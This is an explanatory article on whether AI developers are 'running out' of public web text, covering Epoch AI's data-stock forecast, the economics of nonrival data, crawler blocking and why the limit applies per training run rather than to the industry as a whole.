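# What "running out" of public text means for a single training run

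## What does it mean to say that public text is running out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from text that people wrote and put on the public internet. For about a decade, developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Nature reported in December 2024 that the usable text on the internet grows by less than 10% a year, while the datasets used for training more than double each year. If both trends continued, a single dataset would eventually contain nearly all the usable public text. This is why people often say that artificial intelligence (AI) is "running out" of data.

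Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, has made the strongest form of the claim. In a livestreamed interview on 8 January 2025, he said that "the cumulative sum of human knowledge has been exhausted in AI training" and that this had happened in 2024, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says AI has already gobbled up all human-produced data*. A longer quotation in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says all human data for AI training exhausted in 2024* (2025) shows that he meant "the entire internet, all books ever written, and all interesting videos". A month earlier, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told a research conference that "we have achieved peak data". PetaPixel's *Have AI Companies Run Out of Training Data?* (2025) cites this remark alongside Musk's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still lists "peak data" among the industry's worries.

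"Exhausted" could mean at least three things here. The text may be gone, like the coal in a mined-out seam. One training run may have used all of it. Or the text may still exist, but its owners have blocked developers' access. Musk's sentence fits any of these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

Copying a web page for training leaves the page in place, so the next developer can train on the same words. Comparisons with mining wrongly suggest that the text is gone. In *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out* (O'Brien, 2024), Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the most widely cited forecast, spoke of a "literal gold rush". Selena Deckelmann of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the same reporter that she found it odd to be having "natural resource conversations about human-created data".

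AI developers have lost access to some public text. Nature, citing an audit by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that site owners closed off a growing share of the best and most heavily used web content in three common datasets. The share of tokens closed to crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. News publishers have gone further. Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026) reports that about 79% of large news sites block AI crawlers, though it credits this only to unnamed "recent surveys". Even so, at least two thirds of the content in Longpre's audit was still open in 2024, and owners who block crawlers can still license their text.

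The remaining meaning, which the forecasts rely on, is that a single training run has used all the public text. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, a reply to Musk and Sutskever, rejects "running out" as the wrong way to think about data. That objection seems right for the first meaning, but it doesn't rule out the single-run meaning, which compares the size of a dataset with the size of the stock of public text. Anyone can ask whether the two are equal, but doing so requires a few terms.

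### The basic terms

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or a piece of one. An English token averages about 0.8 words, so a trillion tokens is about 800 billion words. A training run is the complete process of producing one model from a chosen dataset and amount of computation. Its first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token of ordinary text, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers in the model, called parameters, after each batch of predictions. The number of parameters, N, measures the model's size. Loss is the model's average error when it predicts text held back from training, so a lower loss is better.

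Much of the confusion about exhaustion comes from mixing up two ways to count the text in a run. Unique tokens, U, are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Training tokens, D, are all the tokens that the run processes, including repeats. Suppose a developer collects 10 trillion tokens and trains on all of them four times. Then U is 10 trillion and D is 40 trillion. One complete pass through the dataset is an epoch, so this run has four epochs, and D equals U times the number of epochs.

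The stock of public text limits U but not D, which a developer can raise by repeating the same text for as long as there is money for computation, though the repeats may not help. It is not always clear whether a statistic on training data refers to U or D. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) counts unique data points, but a statement that a model "trained on 15 trillion tokens" could refer to either.

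Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The larger 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3 had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The split that yields the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. A 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, known as the Chinchilla study, put it at about 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 was trained on far more, about 214 tokens per parameter, which is called overtraining. Overtraining produces a somewhat worse model for the same compute, but the model is smaller and so costs less to run. It also uses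 more text, so a developer who overtrains reaches the end of the stock sooner.

### When one run has used the whole stock

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at the research institute Epoch AI, makes exhaustion calculable. It compares the data stock, meaning the human-written public text available for training, with the dataset size of the largest training runs. The stock is "fully utilized" when a single run's dataset is as large as the stock. This definition does not depend on how much text all developers have used between them, or on how many have used the same page.

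To project the size of datasets, Villalobos and colleagues made two estimates and gave them equal weight. One extends the past. Across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024, dataset size grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest datasets at the end of that period held around 10 trillion tokens. The other estimate starts from a projection of how much compute developers will be able to afford. With 20 tokens per parameter, N equals D/20, and putting that into C = 6ND gives

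D = √(20C / 6).

Data therefore grows with the square root of compute, and a run with four times the compute needs only twice the text. The two estimates agree closely until about 2030. After that, the compute-based estimate grows more slowly, because chips, electricity and money cannot keep increasing at the earlier rate.

Villalobos and colleagues compared these projections with the stock to produce the forecast that the press took up. Assuming compute-optimal training, their median year for full use of the stock was 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. They based the forecast on trends as of 2024 and published it that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, which is a paper that argues a case.

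The wording of the forecast tends to change when others report it. Nature stayed close to the original, writing that the typical dataset would reach the same size as the stock of public online text. The AI Index from Stanford HAI calls the same range of years an estimated "depletion date". A reader who sees only the second version could easily think that training uses up text the way burning uses up coal.

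### From the indexed web to 300 trillion tokens

In their summary of results, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the effective stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. To get this figure, they start with the raw stock, which is the estimated amount of public text before any filtering, then make a large cut for quality and multiply the result to account for repeated use.

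The raw stock is a product of three numbers:

raw stock = web pages × bytes of plain text per page × tokens per byte.

Nobody has a full count of the pages on the web, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated how many Google has in its index. They took 100 words, measured how often each one appears in a large sample of clean web text, and looked up how many results Google reports for it. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The method is rough. Google reports around half as many results through its ordinary search page as through the programming interface they used, and the method gives no way to tell which count is right.

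An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. These central values give roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's estimate, which comes from treating each number as a range and simulating the product, is 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web, with a sixteenfold 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

The paper gives two other estimates for comparison. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages from which most open training datasets come, holds about 130 trillion tokens. The whole web, including pages that search engines do not reach, such as most of Facebook, may hold 3,100 trillion, which the paper treats as an upper bound on the indexed web.

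Most text on the web, including spam, boilerplate and duplicate pages, is not worth training on. There is no accepted measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues considered one dataset better than another of similar size if training on it gives a better model, a working definition they called fairly vague. They estimated the usable share of web text from two filtering experiments. Guilherme Penedo and colleagues built a dataset of 5 trillion tokens from Common Crawl that did better than collections of hand-picked sources, and their filters removed about 30% of the text. Max Marion and colleagues first filtered Common Crawl text down to 20% of its original size and then discarded half of what was left, and the model trained on the remaining 10% did best. From these results, Villalobos and colleagues judged, with 95% confidence, that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text is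 good enough.

This range greatly affects the result, and it is a judgement based on a small number of experiments. The multiplication also combines mismatched figures, because the percentage refers to text with duplicates removed, while the 510 trillion covers every page in the index, including pages whose text appears elsewhere. If many pages are duplicates, the usable amount is smaller than the multiplication gives.

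Taken at face value, these percentages mean that 10% to 40% of the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion, are unique tokens of usable text. For a developer who has only Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, the same percentages leave 13 to 52 trillion.

The last adjustment is for repetition, because a run can gain from going through its dataset more than once. Experiments by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth at most 3 to 15 times its size in new text. Reaching the top of that range would take a very wasteful number of passes, or epochs, and developers typically use one to four. Villalobos and colleagues therefore capped the multiplier at 5, and their summary gives it as 2 to 5.

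| Starting point | Raw stock | Usable unique tokens (10–40%) | With the highest multiplier (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexed web | 510 trillion | 51–204 trillion | 255–1,020 trillion |
| Common Crawl only | 130 trillion | 13–52 trillion | 65–260 trillion |

Taking the middle of each range gives the headline figure. The geometric mean of 10% and 40% is 20%, and the geometric mean of the multipliers 2 and 5 is a little over 3. Multiplying 510 trillion by 0.2 and then by 3 gives 306 trillion.

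The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes several passes through each usable text. With a multiplier of 5, it corresponds to 60 trillion unique tokens, and with a multiplier of 2, to 150 trillion. Saying that developers could get beyond 300 trillion by training on the same text again therefore counts the repetition twice.

The multiplier also measures the value of repeated text rather than the number of passes. Muennighoff and colleagues asked how much new text would have produced an equally good model in a single epoch. One can call the unit a fresh-equivalent token, meaning the amount of repeated or substitute text that lowers the loss as much as one new token. Since later passes help less than earlier ones, getting five times the value from a text takes more than five passes. A run at the limit might therefore contain 60 trillion unique tokens, count as 300 trillion fresh-equivalent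 tokens, and process more than 300 trillion training tokens.

Whether a run has fully used the stock of public text depends on how repeated tokens are counted. Villalobos and colleagues define dataset size as the number of tokens in the dataset, and they warn in a footnote against confusing this with the number seen in training. But their estimate of the stock includes repetition, so the two can be compared only if the dataset is also counted in fresh-equivalent tokens. If only unique tokens were counted, a run would contain all usable text at 50 to 200 trillion tokens, and most of that range is well below the headline figure.

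The estimated stock also grew about thirtyfold in two years because researchers learned to use more of the existing text. The 2022 version of the forecast put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used all of it by 2024. It assumed that about half of good data had to come from books, scientific papers and other curated sources. Penedo found that well-filtered web text could do better than such sources. Villalobos and colleagues explain that this result raised the estimate fivefold, and that the allowance for repetition raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

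If Musk meant that a single run had taken in all the usable text by the end of 2024, his claim mostly conflicts with the published figures. The largest dataset sizes that developers had disclosed by the spring of that year were around 15 trillion tokens, less than a third of the lowest estimate for the indexed web. But 15 trillion slightly exceeds the amount of text left in Common Crawl after the strictest filter. It also exceeds the 2022 estimate of 10 trillion, which named the same year as Musk did. So his claim is defensible on a narrow view of which text counts, but wrong on the broader view that the same forecasters now take. His reference to all books and videos goes beyond these estimates, which cover text on the web. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the dataset sizes of their recent large models, so nobody outside the companies can settle the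 question.

### What full use does not imply

Villalobos and colleagues write that data will not necessarily hold back scaling when a training dataset uses the full stock of public human text. They point to text generated by models, other kinds of data such as images, non-public text, and methods that get more out of each token. A developer can also keep the text fixed and make the model larger, though they expect the gains from this to level off eventually.

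The same paper also argues that public human text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade, and suggests that progress after 2030 will need new techniques. It predicts that those techniques will arrive, partly because more money will go towards the problem once data is scarcer than compute. That prediction is about how research responds to incentives, and the paper describes its support for it as mostly qualitative.

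Besiroglu warned O'Brien that once developers reach the limit on data, "you can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Developers can still build better models after that, but each improvement takes more resources than before.

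## Does training on a text use it up?

The limit Besiroglu described comes from how much text exists, so a developer would reach it even if nobody had trained a model before. Following a single page through a training run shows whether training itself reduces that amount.

### One page, from the web to the parameters

A small dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, includes an article about the film director's role in editing. The article's row contains its text, its web address, a score of 0.92 for how likely it is to be in English, a length of 6,202 (presumably characters, so about 1,500 tokens), and a label that traces the copy to an early 2026 crawl by Common Crawl.

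The page got into that archive when Common Crawl's crawler requested it from the website. The server sent a copy, as it does for any visitor, and the crawler stored it in a file. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of such requests.

The archive holds raw web code, so a developer next runs a program that extracts the readable text. The result is often untidy, and the row for the film article still begins with menu items such as "Skip to content". The developer then filters the documents. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) describes the usual methods, which are hand-written rules that check each document's length, language and use of symbols, and a small classifier that scores how useful the text is likely to be for training. Developers discard most crawled pages at this stage.

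They also remove near-duplicates. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) used a common method that reduces each document to a short fingerprint computed from all its five-character sequences. When several documents appeared more than 80% alike based on their fingerprints, the program kept only one.

Discarding a page only leaves it out of the new dataset. The page is still on its website and in Common Crawl's archive, and a developer with a different filter may want it. Filters can disagree widely. Ostendorff found that the classifier behind the open dataset DCLM gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while a classifier from another open dataset, Nemotron-CC, scored the English sites higher.

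Suppose the film article survives. A program called a tokenizer turns it into about 1,500 whole numbers, one for each token, and the developer's computers load them in a batch with many other documents. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The less probability it gave to the token that actually follows, the larger the loss. The training algorithm then works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and adjusts the parameter:

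new value = old value − step size × slope of the loss.

The update changes the model but not the article's 1,500 numbers, which are only inputs to the calculation. After the batch, the file on the developer's disk is unchanged, and the developer can read it again in the next epoch. Common Crawl and the website still have their own copies. The run does use up electricity and time on chips.

### Rival and nonrival goods

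Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, start from the observation that data is nonrival. In their 2019 working paper of the same title, they contrast data with rival goods such as a kilogram of rice or an hour of an accountant's time. Any number of firms can use the human genome or a million labelled images at the same time without diminishing them.

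Chips and electricity are rival goods, meaning that one laboratory's use leaves less for others. A text file can be copied for almost nothing, so two developers who each wanted to train a model like the larger Llama 3 could work from the same dataset, but each would have to pay for its own computation. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 250 gigawatts of new electricity by 2033, about half of Europe's all-time peak load. Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations told the magazine that today's grids and power plants cannot supply it.

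Jones and Tonetti build this property into a formula for what a firm produces. Output Y depends on labour L and data D:

Y = D^η × L.

The exponent η (eta) measures how much data matters, and it is 0.06 in the paper's main example. A firm that doubles its workforce needs twice as many desks, but all the workers can use the same data, so output doubles with no new data. If the data doubles as well, output rises by a factor of 2^1.06, or about 2.08. Doubling every input more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns.

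Sharing data between firms has a larger effect. In the model, each firm learns from its own customers and from those of N other firms, so its data is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y.

Here x is the fraction of its own data that the firm uses, x̃ is the fraction of other firms' data open to it, and α is the weight on its own data. If N is 100, α is one half and each firm uses all its own data, the bracket equals 0.5 when firms share nothing and 50.5 when they share everything. Sharing leaves no firm with less data. Output per person varies with the bracket raised to the power η/(1 − η), so this hundredfold increase in data raises output per person by about a third. This is the social gain from wide use that Jones and Tonetti describe.

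Firms may still refuse to share their data, because a firm whose rivals have its data is more likely to lose its market to one of them. In the main example, a firm that sold all its data would face a 20% yearly risk of this. Firms that own their data therefore sell only 13% of it to others, while a planner who weighed output against consumers' privacy would share 56%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this gap lowers welfare by about 7%, and that a government ban on data sales would lower it far more. They favour giving ownership to consumers, who in the example would share 49%.

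Jones and Tonetti caution that these numbers illustrate the model and are not calibrated to the American economy. They are also thinking of data that a company collects privately from its customers, such as records of car journeys. Public web text starts out in the open, so hoarding matters less for it than for private archives.

### The fossil-fuel comparison

Sutskever's remark about "peak data" came from a talk at the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver on 13 December 2024. On a slide that appears in a news report reposted by Low (2024), he called the internet "the fossil fuel of AI". In the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he says data was "created somehow and now we use it and we've hit peak data". Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* ends the sentence with "now we've run out", which is a much stronger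 claim than saying we've hit a peak.

Part of the comparison holds. Like coal, the text built up long before the industry that now depends on it, and there is a finite amount. It also grows slowly compared with demand, at under 10% a year by Nature's figure. Sutskever overstated this when he wrote on a slide that data is "not growing". Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl included about 0.7 billion addresses that its crawler had never visited before. Not all of those pages are newly written, since crawlers also find old pages late and a new address can lead to a copy.

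Unlike burning oil, training on text does not use it up. In a column, Jones and Tonetti use a barrel of oil as their example of a rival good, since no one can use the barrel again once a power station has burned it. A page remains available to every developer after one of them trains on it. The same developer can also return to it years later with better methods, as the thirtyfold rise in the estimated stock shows.

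"Peak" is misleading for the same reason. Peak oil is when yearly extraction is highest. The nearest equivalent for text would be a peak in how much people publish each year, after which the stock would keep growing, but more slowly.

The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests a more generous reading: people can copy data files, unlike oil, but copying them doesn't add knowledge. A second copy of an encyclopedia teaches a model little that it couldn't learn from the first. If Sutskever meant this, he was right about the limit but chose a poor comparison. He also did not expect the limit to end progress. Dastin (2024), in *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, reports that he suggested ways around it, including data that AI systems generate themselves.

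### Losing access

A developer may be unable to get a text even if it is nonrival. Economists call a good excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, whether or not the good is rival. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, an American research centre, credits Vincent and Elinor Ostrom with classifying goods by both properties. Earlier economists had sorted goods mainly by excludability, and the Ostroms added the question of whether one person's use subtracts from another's.

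| | Holder can shut others out | Hard to shut others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | an hour on a chip, a barrel of oil | fish in the sea, a shared pasture |
| **Nonrival** | a news archive behind a paywall | over-the-air television, an open web page |

An open web page starts in the bottom right of the table. Its owner can move it left by putting up a paywall, blocking crawlers or signing an exclusive licence with one developer. Training on the page never moves it to the top row.

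Owners have a commercial reason to restrict access. *Data Market Platforms* (2020) explains that a seller could supply data to everyone who wants it, because copies are free, and that buyers who know this will offer too little. An owner who wants a good price has to create scarcity. But *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) documented deals from 2020 to 2025 and found that most licences are non-exclusive. The owner can therefore sell the same text to several developers, which an oil company cannot do with a barrel of oil.

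Deletion comes closest to using up a text, because the text is gone for everyone once the last copy disappears. But whoever deleted it caused that loss, not the training. Copying pages for training makes such a loss less likely, since a page its owner has taken down may survive in Common Crawl's archive and in the datasets made from it. Whether a developer may lawfully use the surviving copy is a separate question of access.

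News reports sometimes treat lost access to text as depletion. Benzinga's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Rings Alarm Bells* presents Sutskever's talk as a warning that data is running out, and supports this with a study of site owners who block AI companies. The study is evidence of lost access. The effect on a developer may well be the same, since it cannot train on pages it cannot fetch. But an owner can lift a block, so the text is not used up the way burnt fuel is.

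### Many developers, the same pages

Common Crawl is the clearest example of a source that many developers share. The nonprofit has collected pages since 2007, and beSpacific's *Common Crawl* repeats the nonprofit's own count of over 300 billion.

*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists some of the open datasets drawn from this archive. Google made C4 for its T5 model. RedPajama reproduced the training data mix of Meta's first LLaMA model. RefinedWeb, FineWeb and Nvidia's Nemotron-CC followed, each filtered differently from the same archive. Other teams then train on these datasets. The experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), for example, used two from other groups, Nemotron-CC and a version of RefinedWeb.

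Alrashed and Orabona measured how much such collections overlap. They combined seven Arabic datasets, most of them drawn from web crawls. Filtering for quality left 301 billion tokens, and removing near-duplicates reduced that to 178 billion. About 54 billion of these, or 30%, had appeared in at least two of the original datasets, and 1.3 billion had appeared in five. Results for Turkish and Hindi were similar. Several datasets can contain the same page because collecting it or training on it does not use it up. The study measured only open datasets.

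Alrashed and Orabona call the repeated crawling wasteful, but they use the overlap between datasets as a sign of quality. A document is probably good if several teams with different filters all kept it. A model trained only on Arabic text found in at least two datasets did 4.5% better than one trained on the best single dataset.

The shared archive is also smaller than the public web. Ostendorff estimates that each of the crawls he examined missed tens of millions of high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. In his simulations, a crawler that sampled three pages from each site and then fetched more from the promising ones found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per request as one that treated all sites equally. Better crawling could therefore give every user of the archive more good text, even if no new pages were written.

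### Objections

The Center for Growth and Opportunity argues that Jones and Tonetti overrate how useful one firm's data is to another. When the casino company Caesars Entertainment went bankrupt, assessors valued its customer loyalty programme at nearly $1 billion, but according to an official report, it would probably be hard to sell because another company would struggle to absorb it. Researchers at New York University asked engineers and executives what they could build with data exported from Facebook, and concluded that the data was too tailored to Facebook to be much use for anything else.

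The Center also claims that Jones and Tonetti's formula becomes undefined if firms learn only from their own customers. This seems to be a mistake, because setting x̃ to zero still leaves αx in the bracket. Jones and Tonetti work through that case when they model a ban on data sales.

The examples show that some data is worth little outside the firm that collected it. But a loyalty database that nobody else wants is still nonrival, because a second user would not damage it. General text is also much easier to transfer, as we see from teams that train on other groups' datasets. The objection matters more for private company records that a developer might try to license.

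Another objection is that a dataset loses value when competitors have it too. *Equilibrium of Data Markets with Externality* (2023) gives the example of two firms that buy the same consumer data, pursue the same customers and cut into each other's profits. Yang and Kandasamy (2026), in *Pairwise Exchanges of Freely Replicable Goods with Negative Externalities*, model a firm's benefit as the number of datasets it holds, minus β times the number each competitor holds, where β is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the two compete.

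Suppose there are three firms, β is 0.4 for every pair, and two of the firms swap copies of a dataset. Each of the two gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The third firm loses 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, even though its own data is unchanged. It has lost competitive position, which helps explain why firms hoard data, but it can still train as good a model as before. Firms have less of an advantage to lose with public web text, since any competitor with a crawler can get it.

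Oderinwale and Kazlauskas accept that data is nonrival in principle, but they argue that overuse and contamination create "practical rivalry" by making data less useful later. One of their examples is benchmark leakage. A benchmark is a set of test questions, and once a model has trained on the questions, its score is no longer a fair measure of its ability. Training therefore uses up the questions' value as a test of that model, although the questions remain just as useful for training another one.

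Unlike training, publishing machine-written text on the web makes human writing harder to pick out in new crawls. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) assumes in its model that human data becomes more valuable as a result. The older crawls in Common Crawl's archive are unchanged.

AI tools may also reduce how much people write. *AI 正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Huxiu, reports that new questions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell from over 200,000 a month to under 50,000 in the two years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The article also cites research on 24,304 active contributors, in which the most skilled were the most likely to leave. The share of unanswered questions rose from 19.9% to 25.7%. These figures are second-hand. Huxiu also gives the same "over 200,000" for the site's peak in 2014, so it is unclear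 how much of the decline came before ChatGPT.

Even if ChatGPT caused all of it, the decline is in the flow of new text:

stock next year = stock this year + text published − text deleted.

When people ask fewer questions on Stack Overflow, less new text is published, but the older questions and answers stay on the site. The decline also comes from people using the finished model, because they ask the chatbot instead of the forum. Using a forum post doesn't leave less of it for others, so the situation differs from the tragedy of the commons, to which Huxiu compares it. In that tragedy, herders put too many cattle on a shared pasture until the grass is gone.

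Old text can still go out of date. As Huxiu points out, a five-year-old answer may not help with a programming tool that came out this week. Jones and Tonetti even assume that all data becomes worthless after one period, though they do so to simplify their model's mathematics. Text ages whether or not anyone trains on it. If the decline at Stack Overflow spreads to other sites, a developer in 2030 will find less new writing than past growth would suggest and have to rely more on older text.

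## Why does the limit apply to each run and not to the industry's total?

Suppose that twenty laboratories each train a model on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3. Each laboratory has used only a twentieth of the estimated effective stock of public text, which is 300 trillion tokens, and could make its next dataset much larger. The industry has therefore not run out, even though the twenty datasets add up to 300 trillion tokens.

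The sum is too high because it counts a page once for every laboratory that trains on it. The laboratories in this example must be training on some of the same pages, because twenty datasets with no overlap would need 300 trillion unique tokens, and the indexed web has only 51 to 204 trillion usable ones. If all twenty filtered the same crawl in the same way, they might even have the same 15 trillion tokens.

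Counting each page once, however many datasets include it, would show how much of the web developers have used between them. In the example, that total is between 15 and 204 trillion tokens. Musk may have meant something like this by the "cumulative sum of human knowledge". The count would be a reasonable measure of past use, but it wouldn't limit the next run either. Even if every usable page were already in at least one dataset, each laboratory could still add all the pages missing from its own.

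Other laboratories' datasets also have no place in the formula that researchers use to predict a model's loss. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, write the Chinchilla version as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

The loss L, the parameters N and the training tokens D all belong to a single run. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. A bigger model reduces the second term and more text reduces the third, while E is the loss that remains however large both become. A laboratory that trains on 15 trillion tokens can expect the same loss however many other laboratories are training models.

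Using the sum would also distort any forecast. The twenty laboratories would already be at the limit, and a twenty-first would put the industry over it without changing any laboratory's model. A single laboratory whose datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year would take about three and a half years to go from 15 to 300 trillion tokens, however many competitors it has.

Villalobos and colleagues compare the stock of public text with the datasets used to train individual models. Among the larger datasets they list, those of Skywork-13B, XVERSE-65B and PaLM 2 have roughly 4 trillion tokens each, DBRX's has 12 trillion and Llama 3's has 15 trillion. These add up to 39 trillion, but the forecast starts from about 10 trillion, the typical size of the largest ones. News reports can make this distinction unclear. O'Brien wrote that "tech companies will exhaust the supply" of public training data,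 which a reader could easily take to mean the companies' combined use.

### Later models start again

A new model usually starts with random parameters, so it has not yet learned from any text. Its developer can train it on the whole corpus again, including every page used to train earlier models.

Meta trained both the 8-billion-parameter and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model got roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter and the larger one 214, so Villalobos and colleagues describe them as overtrained by close to 100 times and 10 times, respectively. The two runs total about 30 trillion tokens, but the second run needed no new text.

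Two of Meta's more recent models share text more directly. While pre-training Muse Spark, Meta recorded the model's 256 highest scores for possible next tokens at each position in the text. It then trained a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, to match those scores for the first 95% of Muse Glimmer's pre-training, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The scores at each position are only useful together with the text before it, so Muse Glimmer must have been trained on text that was also used to train Muse Spark.

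Some models start from the finished parameters of an earlier model instead of random ones. Alibaba built Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles sound and images as well as text, from Qwen3.5 in this way. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists about 4 trillion tokens for the main stage of training that followed. Any page that Qwen3.5 was trained on would be a repeat for the new model, even if it appeared only once in the new dataset. A comparison between such a model and the stock of public text therefore has to include the earlier model's dataset. The count still covers only the training that led to this one model, not the training other developers do.

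### The same ceiling for everyone

Training on text does not use it up, so every developer faces about the same limit on public text, however much the others train. A laboratory that opened in 2030 could use everything that today's laboratories use, except pages that owners had since deleted or closed off, plus whatever people had written in the meantime.

The ceiling differs between developers because their crawlers, filters and licences differ. A developer that wants only English text also has a lower ceiling than one that wants every language. The number of tokens a rival has trained on does not affect a developer's ceiling.

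Developers can also reach the ceiling at very different times, depending on how much computation they can afford. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that a compute-optimal run using the whole effective stock would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around 8,000 times as much as the larger Llama 3 model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra each took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training compute grew at the same rate from that level at the end of 2023, it would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028, which agrees with the median date in the forecast.

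A developer's choice of model size matters too. Overtraining by a factor of 5 means using √5, or about 2.2, times as much text for the same compute. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that a developer who did this would use the whole stock a year earlier, at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. In their most extreme case, they assume overtraining by a factor of 100, which would have used the whole stock by 2025. No developer has disclosed a run close to that size. Small models such as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 are overtrained by that much, but they need far less text to reach that factor.

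Only a few companies could pay for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP or more. Most developers will run out of money long before they run out of public text in a major language, so the shared limit doesn't affect them in practice yet.

### Private text

Public text is not all that a developer can use. A company may also have its users' posts, its own documents or an archive that it has licensed. Each developer's ceiling is therefore

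public text + the text that this developer alone can use.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that content platforms such as Facebook and Instagram hold on the order of 1,000 trillion tokens of private text, and that messaging services such as WhatsApp hold about the same amount. Adding a high estimate for the indexed web could bring the raw total to 3,000 trillion. If one developer could train on all of it, the limit would come about a year and a half later.

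Villalobos and colleagues doubt that anyone will train on people's messages and social media posts. People wrote their messages without expecting a company to train on them, so doing so would be a grave violation of privacy and would probably lead to legal challenges. Social media posts are also likely to be of much lower quality than web pages. And the text is spread over several platforms whose owners have competing interests.

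The industry's total can overstate how much text a single run can use. Suppose public text is worth 300 trillion fresh-equivalent tokens and three companies each hold private text worth another 100 trillion. The total is 600 trillion, but each company can use only 400 trillion. A run on 600 trillion would require the three to pool their archives, and each would then lose whatever advantage its own archive gave it.

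Private text also delays the limit less than its size suggests. If datasets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a company would go from 300 to 400 trillion tokens in about four months, so an extra 100 trillion tokens of private text would delay the limit by only about that long. An archive of that size could still be valuable to its owner, because once several developers have all the public text, private text is one of the few kinds of data that could set a company's model apart.

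A model can benefit from two companies' text without the companies pooling it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the parameters of its Kimi K2.5 model. Cursor, which makes programming software, continued pre-training the finished model on a large, mostly code dataset, according to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The loss on Cursor's internal code kept falling throughout the run. Cursor's model thus benefited from Moonshot's dataset, although Cursor needed only the parameters. A company with a private archive could do the same with any model whose parameters are public. This would not let it add the archives of rivals that don't release their models' parameters.

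### Small languages and closed archives

A run may reach the limit for a particular language while it is still far below the limit for text in general. Muennighoff and colleagues used 100 million unique tokens in some experiments. They note that this is about what a developer could expect for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering OSCAR, a multilingual collection of web text. By their formula, the compute-optimal model for 100 million tokens has about 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth as many as the larger Llama 3.

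Muennighoff and colleagues contrast this with MT-NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model that would have needed 11 trillion tokens to be compute-optimal. Most languages have several orders of magnitude less text than that. So in 2023, developers of large models in most languages were already short of text, years before the dates forecasters give for the web as a whole.

A developer training a large multilingual model could include every usable Basque page and barely change the size of the dataset. At 100 million tokens, Basque would make up less than 0.001% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Even if the developer added enough English text to make the English part twenty times larger, the Basque part could grow only through repetition.

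Luxembourgish has little text for training language models. For the two models in *ltzGLUE* (2026), researchers gathered news articles, readers' comments, transcripts of radio interviews and podcasts, speeches in parliament, chat-room messages, Wikipedia, example sentences from a dictionary, and a million sentences from a web crawl. They still describe the result as small. A second laboratory training a Luxembourgish model would have to start from much the same sources.

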